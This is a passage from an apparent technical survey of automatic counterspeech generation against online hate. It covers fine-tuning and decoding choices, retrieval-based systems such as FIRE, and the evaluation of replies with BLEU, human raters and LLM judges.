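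### What the training rewards

Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to lower a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the human reply:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(word t | post, words before t)

The sum runs over the n words of the reply. If the next word in the human-written reply is "contribute" and the model gave it a probability of 0.05, that word adds 3.0 to the sum, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.7.

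The formula does not measure whether the reply suits the post. The model can lower its loss by using the post or by learning phrases that many replies share, and learning shared phrases is often easier. A phrase that occurs in 100 replies shapes the parameters 100 times, while a figure about migrants' taxes may do so once, so removing repeated replies before training changes what the model learns. Each word also has the same weight, so the name or number that makes a reply specific counts no more than "the".

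### Beam search against sampling

Tekiroğlu and colleagues fine-tuned five models (BERT, GPT-2, DialoGPT, BART and T5) on Multitarget-CONAN and tested each with four decoding rules. One was beam search, keeping five partial replies at a time. The other three sampled each word from a limited set: the 40 most likely words (top-k), the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 92 per cent (top-p), or a combination of the two. They did not test greedy decoding, which is beam search with a single partial reply.

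Two trained annotators scored a sample of 1,000 replies for specificity and suitability on a scale of 1 to 5. Suitability meant how well a reply fit the post and the guidelines that NGOs follow. The annotators also marked the replies they would be willing to edit and use.

| Decoding | Repetition rate | Specificity | Suitability | Would edit and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 21.6 | 2.50 | 3.94 | 83% |
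| Top-k and top-p | 11.4 | 2.65 | 3.32 | 76% |
| Top-p | 11.3 | 2.69 | 3.15 | 72% |
| Top-k | 10.1 | 2.72 | 3.16 | 72% |

Beam search doubled the repetition rate despite a penalty for reusing words, presumably because the penalty applies within a single reply, while the rate is measured across many. But the annotators preferred its replies on everything except specificity, and sampling lost more in suitability than it gained in specificity. An organisation whose staff check every draft can still use sampling, since they can discard the bad replies. For unsupervised posting, the results in the table favour beam search, provided the operator accepts sending similar replies to everyone.

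The choice of model made as large a difference. GPT-2 had a repetition rate of 7.7 and the best specificity, 2.88. BART had a repetition rate of 20.7, but the annotators found its replies the most suitable. BERT was the most repetitive, producing lines such as "they are our brothers and sisters" for any group. GPT-2 had an advantage because an earlier copy of it had drafted most of the dataset, but DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit conversations, did nearly as well.

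### Writing several replies and keeping one

When sampling produces varied replies of uneven quality, a program can generate many and keep the best. Zhu and Bhat (2021) proposed this in *Generate, Prune, Select* to avoid replies like "Please refrain from using such language". Their first module generates a varied pool of candidates, the second removes ungrammatical ones, and the third picks the candidate most relevant to the post. In experiments on three datasets, the replies became more diverse and more relevant.

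Choosing among candidate replies can only yield a specific reply if one of the candidates is specific. In Song and colleagues' comparison, the reply chosen from ten Llama 2 candidates was no more specific than a single prompted reply. Tekiroğlu and colleagues also kept the best of several candidates, but they chose by similarity to the human-written reply. That is fair for comparing models, but a generator in actual use has no human-written reply to compare against, so its replies would probably be worse than the ones they selected.

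A program can also correct a reply after writing it. Fanton and colleagues had saved GPT-2's drafts alongside the reviewers' corrections, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 to turn the drafts into the corrected versions. When shown new replies, annotators preferred the second model's version 37 per cent of the time and the original 19 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. The test cases came from the replies that the second model had changed most, so the average benefit is likely to be smaller.

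### Changing what the model attends to

In *Weigh Your Own Words*, Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023) suspected that GPT-2 writes vague replies because it relies on only a few words in the post. For each word it writes, GPT-2 gives each earlier word a share of its "attention", and the shares add up to one. Words with larger shares have more influence on what comes next. If a post is about migrants and the welfare state, a model that attends mostly to "migrant" will write a reply that fits any post about migrants.

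Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its attention:

H = −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the share that goes to word j. Four words with a share of 0.25 each give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17. In 200 replies that people had already rated, those with higher entropy tended to be more specific (correlation 0.42).

The researchers tried two additions to the loss. The first rewards even attention:

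new loss = old loss − α × average H

The constant α sets the strength of the reward. The second addition instead pulls the model's attention towards a chosen distribution, in which words naming the group or the prejudice ("migrants", "steal") receive a fixed share and the remaining words split the rest equally.

The table gives the specificity ratings, with repetition rates in brackets. Contrastive search is a decoding rule that avoids words too similar to what the model has just generated.

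| Test posts | Decoding | Ordinary loss | Even attention | Attention to chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in the training data | Contrastive search | 2.62 (11.8) | 2.45 (13.1) | 2.47 (12.9) |
| Groups in the training data | Beam search | 2.60 (16.6) | 2.62 (17.9) | 2.52 (21.5) |
| Group left out of training | Contrastive search | 2.18 (13.5) | 2.26 (14.1) | 2.25 (14.1) |
| Group left out of training | Beam search | 2.10 (20.0) | 2.29 (22.2) | 2.13 (21.4) |

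Specificity fell in three of four comparisons for familiar groups. It rose in all four for unfamiliar groups, but by less than 0.2 on a five-point scale. Repetition rose in every comparison, although the paper's summary describes the replies as more diverse. Uneven attention may be more a result of vague writing than a cause of it, in which case correcting it would not help much.

### Asking for a strategy, and rewarding the result

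Another remedy is to tell the model which kind of reply to write. Training then estimates P(reply | post, strategy), so the probability of a stock denunciation depends on the strategy requested. It would be low for "informative", because stock denunciations would hardly occur among replies with that label.

CoARL, the generator that Hengle and colleagues built on their IntentCONAN data, first learns to explain what a post implies. It then learns to write the dataset's four kinds of reply, with a small set of extra parameters for each task. In the last stage, the model writes replies, a reward function scores them for effectiveness and lack of toxicity, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. This is a form of preference optimisation in which other models supply the preferences. Hengle and colleagues report that CoARL beat earlier generators and performed comparably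 to ChatGPT.

The strategy also affects the quality of the reply. When Lin and colleagues named a strategy and included the news article, requests for humour and sarcasm gave the most diverse replies, while requests for facts or warnings gave the best arguments.

A reward can undo these gains if it measures the wrong thing. This may be why reinforcement learning produced the least specific replies in Song and colleagues' comparison. That model used a method by Hong et al. (2024), which the survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) describes as rewarding replies for encouraging civil engagement and reducing incivility. CoARL's reward does not directly target specificity either. A developer could instead reward a reply by how much its score drops on a swap check.

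### Looking things up first

A model without information about a claim can only give a vague or fabricated answer. In *Counter with Evidence!*, Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) tried to prevent both with FIRE, a system that divides the work between two copies of Qwen3, a small 1.7-billion-parameter model.

The first copy analyses the post. It names the group under attack, writes a search query and sorts the post into one of five types: misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation, or an opinion with no factual claim. For the first three types, the system searches the web. The second copy then writes the reply from the analysis, the search results and similar examples from a collection of 3,912 annotated posts and replies. The researchers trained only the program that finds these examples, which is much smaller than either copy.

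Thirty raters compared FIRE with Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on the same collection, and preferred FIRE in 86 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the question. Removing the web search lowered FIRE's factuality score from 0.97 to 0.83, while removing the first copy, which decides what kind of claim a post makes, lowered it to 0.62. That decision therefore seems to matter more than having search results.

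These factuality scores can be too low, because a program checks each reply against evidence stored in the dataset and may count a true statement as unsupported if it is based on other evidence. Systems without a search tool will lose more points this way.

The published example is also less specific than it first looks. The tuned Llama answered the claim that no Muslims are compatible with Western society by saying that Muslims are diverse and that integration "varies across countries". FIRE gave a proper counterexample, Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, but then added that diversity enriches societies and that differences foster "mutual growth", which could be said in reply to a post about almost any minority.

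### Naming the stereotype and its scope

In *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) added an analysis of the post to the prompt but did not search for evidence. Native speakers labelled 496 posts in English, Spanish and Italian. For each stereotype, they recorded whether it was explicit or implied, what kind of trait it assigned to the group (such as low intelligence or criminality), and whether it generalised to most of the group, to every member, or to the group's supposed nature, as in "women are shallow by nature".

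Several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters then answered each post under four conditions. Ministral performed best, and three native speakers per language rated its replies to 25 posts and picked a favourite reply to each. The table gives the English ratings and the votes from all three languages.

| What the prompt contained | Specificity | Cogency | Votes (of 225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post | 4.31 | 3.24 | 11 |
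| The post and the implied stereotype | 3.96 | 2.79 | 10 |
| The post and the labels | 4.87 | 4.36 | 71 |
| The post, the stereotype and the labels | 4.83 | 4.57 | 133 |

Spelling out the stereotype by itself lowered the overall ratings in English and Italian and barely changed them in Spanish. Most of the improvement came from the labels, perhaps because they gave the model information about what was wrong with the claim, not only what the claim was.

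But people wrote these labels, and they agreed only moderately on whether a post contained a stereotype. An automatic system would have to produce the labels itself and would make mistakes. Voters may also have favoured longer replies. In one published Italian example, about abortion, the reply with full labels is more than twice as long as the reply without any. The longer reply gives reasons why women have abortions and refers to human rights bodies, but it also repeats a sexist insult to deny it, which Lepoutre warns against. The study's factuality scale counts how many facts a reply gives, so it would not detect invented facts like those Lisker and colleagues found.

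### Prompting without any training

Neither FIRE nor the labelled prompts change the language model's parameters, which raises the question of whether fine-tuning is worthwhile. Saha and colleagues tested how well models write counterspeech without being trained on it or shown examples. They compared ChatGPT, Flan-T5, and three sizes each of GPT-2 and DialoGPT on posts from four datasets. A classifier scored ChatGPT's replies 120 per cent higher for counterspeech quality than the other models' replies. Their argument scores were also 35 per cent higher, but they were 35 per cent harder to read. Larger versions of GPT-2 and DialoGPT wrote more toxic replies than smaller ones.

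They also steered the older models by supplying the first few words of the reply, such as "I also belong" for affiliation or "Please do not say" for denouncing. Openings the researchers wrote themselves worked best for facts, humour and denouncing, while openings taken from human replies did better for affiliation. The study compares only models that had not been fine-tuned, so it doesn't show whether prompting beats fine-tuning. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) concludes from several such studies that no method is always best, though prompted large models have sometimes beaten smaller fine-tuned ones.

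Nath and colleagues make the more direct comparison, because they used the same models in four ways. These are the results for Mistral 7B:

| Method | Diversity | Correct type and strategy | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Five human examples in the prompt | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| One similar example, with its evidence | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

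Fine-tuned models scored higher than prompted ones except on diversity, which hardly changed. Their largest lead is in the third column, where a model has to identify the type of post and answer with the strategy the dataset assigns to that type. Fine-tuned models have seen thousands of examples of this convention, which prompted models have to guess. Adding a single well-chosen example to the prompt closed most of the gap in factuality. No human raters compared the fine-tuned models with the prompted ones.

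### A test in which training made replies worse

Cima and colleagues did ask people, and got the opposite result. They used a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that could already follow instructions. They fine-tuned copies on up to three collections: Multitarget-CONAN (which they call MultiCONAN), the crowd workers' replies on Reddit from Qian and colleagues, and thousands of ordinary replies from political forums on Reddit. They also varied the prompt, adding up to two earlier messages from the conversation and either ten of the user's past comments or a summary of twenty. There were 36 sensible combinations.

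Every version answered the same 128 toxic comments from five American political forums. The researchers told the model that it was a moderator and asked for a brief, respectful response. They then ranked the 36 versions by automatic scores and chose seven for human rating. One was the baseline, the untuned model given only the comment. The other six were the highest- and lowest-ranked versions from each of three groups, which used context about the community or conversation, about the user, or both.

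Crowd workers rated 20 typical replies from each of the seven. One group of 2,444 saw only the comment and the reply, and another 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the user. They scored each reply on relevance, adequacy as counterspeech and truthfulness. They also rated whether it seemed machine-written and whether it would persuade the comment's author to be civil or return the conversation to civil discussion.

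The untuned model given the conversation and the user's past comments did best overall. When raters couldn't see the context, they found its replies significantly more adequate than the baseline's and more likely to persuade the author. When they could see it, most of the model's advantages were not statistically significant, though raters found its replies better fitted to the situation. The untuned model given only the conversation performed about as well. All four fine-tuned versions seemed more human than the baseline, but they scored lower on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and persuasiveness in both experiments.

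Raters agreed with each other hardly more than by chance, so the score for any single reply means very little. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because two separate groups of people ranked the same versions highest and lowest, which careless clicking would not have produced.

The automatic scores gave a very different order from the raters', placing the two best-liked versions at the bottom of their groups. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the automatic ranking scored −0.05 against the first set of raters and −0.43 against the second, while the two sets of raters scored 0.62 against each other. With seven versions, −0.43 could easily be chance. Part of the mismatch also arises because one of the automatic scores rewarded replies for differing from the baseline's, which counts against any version that still resembles the untuned model.

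### What the fine-tuned models had lost

To find out what went wrong, Cima and colleagues looked for three faults. They called a reply "unframed" if it had no sign of an intervention, meaning no instruction to the comment's author, no opening command and no appeal to a norm such as respect. A "degenerate" reply was very short, broke off or copied a long run of words from the comment. A toxic reply scored above 0.5 on Perspective, Google's tool for rating abusive language.

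| Training data | Added to the prompt | Unframed | Degenerate | Toxic | Mean length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Conversation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Conversation, past comments | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| Crowd workers | Past comments | 35.9% | 27.3% | 5.5% | 12 |
| MultiCONAN, crowd workers | Past comments | 65.6% | 19.5% | 3.1% | 14 |
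| MultiCONAN, Reddit replies | Nothing | 80.5% | 26.6% | 13.3% | 19 |
| MultiCONAN, Reddit replies | Conversation, past comments | 90.6% | 40.6% | 8.6% | 17 |

The prompts in the third and last rows had the same contents, but only the fine-tuned model stopped intervening, so too much information in the prompt cannot be the cause.

After training on MultiCONAN alone, 82.8 per cent of replies were unframed, compared with none before. Cima and colleagues explain that MultiCONAN's counter-narratives rebut a claim without addressing the person who made it, so the model learned to do the same. They found that the ordinary Reddit replies made this worse and also taught the model to be abusive. About 19 per cent of the Reddit training pairs were toxic, compared with 5 per cent in MultiCONAN, and adding the Reddit pairs raised the share of toxic output from 0.8 to 13.3 per cent. Including the user's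 own abusive comments in the prompt slightly lowered the toxicity of the Reddit-trained versions, so those comments did not cause the increase. A filter could remove the toxic replies but would leave the far larger number that don't intervene.

The diagnosis fits examples such as "I think it's more about the color than anything else", which one fine-tuned version wrote under a comment about a political slogan. The reply sounds human but doesn't address the toxic comment. There may also be a simpler problem. In the table, between a fifth and two fifths of the fine-tuned replies were degenerate, and people would dislike those whatever style the model had learned.

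### What the raters liked

The best-rated version's replies were also full of templated phrases. Its reply to a comment that called the Christian god genocidal contained "Hi there!", an acknowledgement that the user might have strong feelings, and a request for help creating "a welcoming and inclusive community for everyone". Cima and colleagues found at least one stock moderation phrase in 90 per cent of the replies from untuned versions. The untuned replies resembled each other much more than the fine-tuned ones did, but they shared slightly more words with the comments they answered, so they were not entirely general.

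Each rater saw only 14 replies from seven versions, so repetition was as hard to notice as in the Mistral experiment. The questionnaire also favoured polite requests to calm down, because it defined counterspeech for the raters as a response that aims to encourage "more respectful and constructive communication", and both persuasion questions were about civility. The experiment is good evidence that people accept such a request when they see it once, but it cannot show how they would feel after seeing it many times.

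### How far the result carries

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards. Cima and colleagues repeated the generation with a newer model, Qwen3 8B, but evaluated it only with the automatic scores that had conflicted with their raters' judgments. Newer models follow instructions better, which should help the untuned versions. It is unknown whether they would also keep more of that ability after fine-tuning.

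The amount of training data is unclear too. The paper twice gives the size of MultiCONAN as 500 pairs, but the dataset has 5,003, the figure that Tekiroğlu and colleagues, Bonaldi and colleagues, and Saha and colleagues all give. If 500 is a mistake, the model was trained on a normal amount of data. If the researchers did use only 500 pairs, their model may have learned the short, impersonal style of the replies without seeing enough of the arguments, and a fair test of the dataset would require training on the rest. The failure analysis also contains a discrepancy, since it counts 6,912 replies, but 36 versions and 128 comments would give 4,608.

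A bigger limitation is the mismatch between the training data and the test comments. The responses in MultiCONAN address stereotypes about groups such as migrants and women, while the test comments came from political arguments and were mostly obscene or insulting. One comment read, in full, "Ahh ya sorry! Forgot about that idiot haha," which contains no claim for a counter-narrative to answer.

Other experiments have had better results from fine-tuning. In Song and colleagues' comparison, it made a smaller Llama 2's replies more specific and harder to tell from a person's. This is compatible with Cima and colleagues' findings, since a reply can engage with the content of a post and still work poorly as a moderator's message. Even in their study, a family of fine-tuned versions scored highest on the automatic measure of specific content.

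### Matching the data to the purpose

Being "unframed" is a fault only in a reply meant to correct someone's behaviour. "Migrants, taken together, pay in more than they receive" would count as unframed because it contains no command or appeal to respect, yet it may be just what an undecided bystander needs. Training on MultiCONAN taught Llama 2 to write as the dataset's creators intended, but the experiment then used the model for a different purpose, correcting behaviour.

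Developers need to decide whom the replies are for before they choose the training data. For messages from a moderator, they need examples that address the person who wrote the hateful post and ask for a change, though a current chat model can probably write such a message from a prompt without this training. For replies aimed at bystanders, they need counter-narratives about the groups and claims the program will have to handle, and raters to judge whether each reply answers the claim. Ordinary forum replies can teach a model to sound like a member of the community, but only after someone has removed those that are abusive or agree with the hateful post.

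Using human replies as examples in the prompt may avoid the choice between fluent but templated replies and a damaged model. The model keeps its ability to follow instructions, and the examples show it how to argue. Prompting GPT-4 with five human replies and a named strategy increased the diversity of its output more than any change to the loss did for GPT-2. The system in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* searches Multitarget-CONAN for the examples closest in meaning to each new post. The paper does not test whether this improves the replies. It could make them worse, because the closest example to a post repeating a familiar stereotype may well be one of the dataset's stock answers.

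## Evaluating generated replies

In Cima and colleagues' experiment, relying on the automatic scores would have meant discarding the two versions that people liked best. Automatic evaluation is still appealing because human rating is slow and expensive and exposes raters to a lot of hate speech. Most automatic methods either compare a reply with a reference response or use another language model to rate it.

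### Comparison with reference responses

BLEU comes from machine translation and ROUGE from summarisation, where a good output should closely resemble a human-written reference. BLEU calculates the share of the reply's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the reply is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. BERTScore compares words by meaning, so "doctors" partly matches "nurses".

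Suppose a post claims that immigrants are stealing our resources, and the reference reply is "That is not true, because immigrants pay more in tax than they take out." One generator produces "That is not true and it is not okay to say." Another produces "Hospitals would close without nurses and doctors who came from abroad."

The generic reply has 11 words. Four of them match the reference, as do 3 of its 10 two-word runs, 2 of its 9 three-word runs and 1 of its 8 four-word runs. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.23, and the penalty for being three words shorter than the reference reduces the BLEU score to 0.18. The hospital reply is the only one that answers the claim, but it scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

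| Reply | BLEU, one reference | ROUGE-L, one reference | ROUGE-L, two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Hospitals | 0 | 0 | 0.54 |

The last column adds a second reference, "Our health service would collapse without doctors and nurses who came from abroad", and counts the better match. This raises the hospital reply's score because the second reference makes the same argument. A reply that used a third good argument, or a joke, would still score close to zero. Extra references also never lower the score of a generic reply. If one of them is a stock sentence, as many in the crowd workers' dataset are, a model that copies it gets a perfect score.

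Real references vary just as much. *A LLM-Based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2024) quotes two replies from CONAN to the claim that Muslims have nothing to enrich our culture. One lists money, expertise and tasty food, and the other is by someone who owes their surgery to a Muslim. CONAN's English part has nearly 13 replies per post, counting paraphrased posts separately, but Multitarget-CONAN has only 1.35, so most of its posts have a single reference. None of these measures takes the post into account.

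### What human raters score

Human raters can read the post, but they need to know what to look for. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *CSEval*, collected expert scores for 7,926 replies that five systems had generated to 2,223 posts. They used four dimensions:

- **Relevance** (1 to 5): whether the reply addresses the central theme of the post.
- **Coherence** (1 to 5): whether it refutes the prejudice with specific, logical arguments.
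- **Aggressiveness** (1 to 5, lower is better): how confrontational or abusive it is.
- **Suitability** (1 to 3): whether someone could post it without editing.

The table summarises three of the replies to a post about Black people, immigration and work.

| Reply | Relevance | Coherence | Aggressiveness | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for empathy and an inclusive community | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
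| Calls the post racist and ignorant, then adds a short argument | 3.4 | 2.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Explains that legal status does not depend on race and that Black people work in many sectors | 4.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The call for empathy would fit almost any hateful post, and its low relevance score reflects that. Yet it scored as high as the best reply on coherence, even though the definition of coherence requires specific arguments. The experts seem to have rewarded smooth writing, so a templated reply would have done well in an evaluation that reported only coherence and politeness.

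Specificity alone is also a poor measure of quality. Zubiaga and colleagues had two annotators rate nine systems' replies to ten posts. A fine-tuned version of Zephyr, a 2023 chat model, scored highest on specificity, with 4.75 out of 5, but only 2.30 overall, probably because its replies were often incoherent. Saha and colleagues found that no model trained on CrowdCounter came first on every automatic measure. Llama models wrote the most relevant replies, while Flan-T5 wrote the most varied and grammatical ones.

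### Scales, pairs and blind comparison

Raters can score each reply on a scale or choose the better of two. Scales show how large a difference is, but people find it hard to tell a 3 from a 4 and may use the scale differently. Choosing is easier, but the number of choices grows quickly. With nine systems there are 36 pairs, so comparing them all on just 20 posts took Zubiaga and colleagues 720 judgements. Their three annotators agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.42 on CONAN and 0.58 on Multitarget-CONAN. (Kappa is agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.)

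CSEval's experts also needed practice to agree. In a first round of 500 replies, their agreement was 0.47 on a similar scale. After they discussed their disagreements and saw each other's scores, agreement rose to 0.68 in a second round of 1,000, though suitability stayed the most disputed dimension. Each expert then rated a separate set alone, so most scores in the collection are one person's opinion.

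"Expert" here means someone who had published or written a thesis on hate speech or counterspeech, which is different from answering hate speech for a living. Jones, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models*, used crowd workers because they had no access to NGO operators. The workers had to read training material and pass a test, and the researchers checked every score and its written explanation. These steps probably made the ratings careful, but the workers may not have applied an operator's standards. One reply to a post against immigrants' rights called for respect, unity and inclusivity without otherwise addressing the post, and the workers gave it four stars out of five.

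A fair comparison with human writing also requires hiding who wrote each reply. CSEval's experts saw a reference response next to the machine replies, which gave them a common standard but may have led them to reward similarity to it. Zubiaga and colleagues instead entered the human replies in their tournament as a ninth competitor. Zephyr, prompted without fine-tuning, practically tied with the human replies, winning 18.0 per cent of the points to their 17.6 per cent.

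### Three generators and 29 readers

Zheng et al. compared three approaches on 60 hateful tweets about race, immigration, Muslims and Jews. The first used a fine-tuned GPT-2, and the second an untuned GPT-3, to identify the target of the tweet and the claim it implied. In both, a program then inserted the target and claim into one of 20 templates adapted from Qian and colleagues' crowd-written replies. In the third, they prompted the May 2023 version of ChatGPT for a reply of fewer than 40 words.

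Each of 29 participants saw all 60 tweets with the three replies, which gives 1,740 pairs of a tweet and a participant.

| Question | GPT-2 template | GPT-3 template | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the tweet correctly | 59.4% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
| Names the right target | 84.1% | 90.7% | 62.8% |
| Could make the targets feel better (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 3.40 | 3.45 |
| Could help others empathise (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.43 | 3.50 |
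| Preferred reply | 16.8% | 35.1% | 40.9% |

In the remaining 7.3 per cent of cases, participants rejected all three. Zheng et al. call ChatGPT the most consistent, as its results varied least from tweet to tweet. Its lead over the GPT-3 templates was small, however, and on the two questions about effect it could be due to chance. A fixed sentence with the right claim filled in did nearly as well as a freely generated reply, at least when readers answered questions about one tweet at a time.

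ChatGPT was also repetitive. Its replies had an average similarity of about 0.75, compared with about 0.20 for the tweets (the paper's text appears to swap the two figures). Replies to anti-immigrant tweets were as similar to replies on the other three topics as to one another, which is strong evidence of a template. Participants who left comments mostly wanted direct replies that addressed what the tweet said.

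The templates could produce badly wrong replies when GPT-3 misinterpreted a tweet. One tweet complained that the English Defence League, a far-right group, had attacked Muslims but not Black people. GPT-3 identified the League as the victim, and the reply called the tweet hate speech against it. Even so, 65 per cent of participants said the reply showed an understanding of the tweet.

Zheng et al. conclude that people choose replies for their quality (whether they show understanding and name the right target) and not for their perceived effect. The analysis doesn't show this, because it uses only participants' ratings of the replies they chose. For instance, people who chose ChatGPT's reply over GPT-2's were less likely to say that it named the right target, but this probably means only that ChatGPT's replies named targets less often.

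### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates replies in place of human raters. Researchers give it the post, one or two replies and a definition of what to assess, and it scores a single reply or picks the better of two. Unlike BLEU, it can take the post into account and needs no reference reply.

Jones and colleagues had judges rate 180 replies for specificity, opposition to the post, relatedness, toxicity and fluency. The average of GPT-4's five scores correlated at 0.81 with the crowd workers' average, and Vicuna, an open model from 2023, reached 0.82. The correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore were close to zero or slightly negative. On a related task, *Dynamic Knowledge Integration for Evidence-Driven Counter-Argument Generation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgments and people's on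 75 counter-arguments.

Part of the high correlation in the counterspeech test comes from the mix of replies. The 180 replies came from ChatGPT, Vicuna and DialoGPT, a much weaker model whose replies were often incoherent, so a judge gets a good correlation by scoring DialoGPT's replies lower. On Vicuna's replies alone, the correlation was lower. On ChatGPT's alone, the workers' scores were so similar that Jones and colleagues considered the correlation uninformative. They also found that GPT-4 often underrated Vicuna's replies, and suggest that it gives lower scores to text unlike its own.

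CSEval provides a harder test, with far more replies and expert scores. The table gives rank correlations with the experts.

| Measure | Relevance | Coherence | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, calibrated | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Mistral, calibrated | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, plain instruction | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
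| GPT-4, calibrated | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

Hengle and colleagues calibrated each language model they used as a judge by having it write its own scoring steps, testing the steps on up to 500 replies that experts had scored, and having it revise them using the cases where its scores differed most from the experts'. This clearly helped GPT-4 but did little for the two open models, which were no better than BERTScore at judging coherence.

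Hengle and colleagues also tested whether judges rank the systems in the order people prefer, and reported NDCG scores between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1. NDCG adds up the value of the ranked items, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the total for a perfect order. If five items are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, a random order scores 0.86 on average, so these results may be little better than chance.

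Zubiaga and colleagues' tournament used JudgeLM, a model trained on GPT-4's verdicts, as its judge. JudgeLM's ranking of the nine systems had a reported correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking, compared with at most 0.50 for the older measures. The published scores don't quite support the 0.88 figure, because the paper lists the human replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, although their share of the points, 9.0 per cent, is only the sixth highest. Ranking the systems by their points gives a correlation of 0.70.

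The figure was 9.0 per cent from JudgeLM and 17.6 per cent from people. To explain the gap, Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that JudgeLM scored long, detailed replies higher, while their annotators preferred short ones, and that it could not distinguish true claims from false ones. It also gave good scores when Llama 2 apologised and declined to write a reply. Evaluating replies with JudgeLM could therefore reward a model for inventing statistics or refusing to reply.

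### A contest decided by a judge

JudgeLM also determined the official ranking in a 2025 contest that Bonaldi, Vallecillo-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) describe in *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*. Eleven teams generated replies in English, Italian, Spanish and Basque. One annotator had written the 596 English reference replies, using background sentences that a search program supplied. Experts corrected machine translations of those replies.

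The two kinds of automatic score produced nearly opposite results. The winning team in English, MilaNLP, came ninth of eleven by BERTScore, and the team with the best BERTScore came sixth by JudgeLM. Replies from fine-tuned models resembled the references because the models had learned to write like the annotator, often by copying the background sentences. Models without fine-tuning wrote longer replies, averaging 58 words against 32, and JudgeLM gave them more than twice as many points. Because JudgeLM has a known bias toward longer replies, it is hard to say how much of their success came from length.

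Two of the top four English teams had also used JudgeLM to choose or improve their replies, one of them in only some of its entries. The rules allowed this, and the organisers had supplied the evaluation code. But a score that competitors can optimise directly is no longer an independent measure of quality. The English references finished behind five of the teams. The organisers read some of the output, but they published no human ranking to show whether those teams wrote better replies.

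### Agreement on single replies

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, tested whether LLM judges give individual replies the same scores as experts do. They used 12 open-weight models, released between 2023 and early 2025 and with 7 to 141 billion parameters, to score 1,400 human-written replies from CSEval on the four dimensions. They tested each model with three kinds of prompt: a definition alone, a definition with examples, and a definition with a list of questions to consider.

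They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and an expert each call half of the replies usable. They would agree on 50 per cent by chance. If they agree on 60 per cent, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.2. For scores from 1 to 5, Alali and colleagues used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when the two scores are close.

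| Comparison | Highest kappa |
|---|---|
| Judge and experts, scoring one reply | 0.19 |
| Judge and experts, choosing between replies to the same post | 0.25 |
| Judge and experts, choosing between replies to different posts | 0.13 |
| Two judges, choosing between replies to the same post | 0.76 |

The best result for single replies came from Qwen 2.5 72B on coherence. Its rank correlation with the experts on coherence looks much better, at 0.42, but correlation ignores the level of the scores. If an expert scores four replies 1, 1, 2 and 2 and the judge scores them 4, 4, 5 and 5, the order matches perfectly but kappa is zero. Such a judge could help rank replies, but its scores couldn't show which ones are good enough to post.

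No model scored suitability, the dimension closest to that decision, better than chance. Larger models were more accurate only when choosing between two replies, and neither examples nor questions reliably helped. Scoring the two replies separately and comparing the scores, instead of asking for a choice, raised Qwen's kappa from 0.25 to 0.35, but this improvement did not hold across models.

Four of the models scored every reply 1 in 47 of their 48 tests, even though a 1 means "not relevant" on one scale and "not aggressive" on another. The researchers had made the models output a score without any reasoning, and these four may have had more trouble with that format than with judging the replies. Some of them did noticeably better when comparing replies in pairs.

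The judges agreed with one another much more than with people. OLMo 2 32B and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.76 on coherence, while OLMo's agreement with the experts on the same pairs was 0.21. On suitability, two judges reached 0.75 with each other and about zero with the experts. Models trained on similar text apparently score counterspeech similarly, so agreement among several judges is poor evidence that they are right. For the automatic part of their evaluation, Damo and colleagues relied on agreement among three small judges, two of which had also generated replies for the experiment. Their ratings by native speakers are stronger evidence.

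### Ranking systems is easier than judging replies

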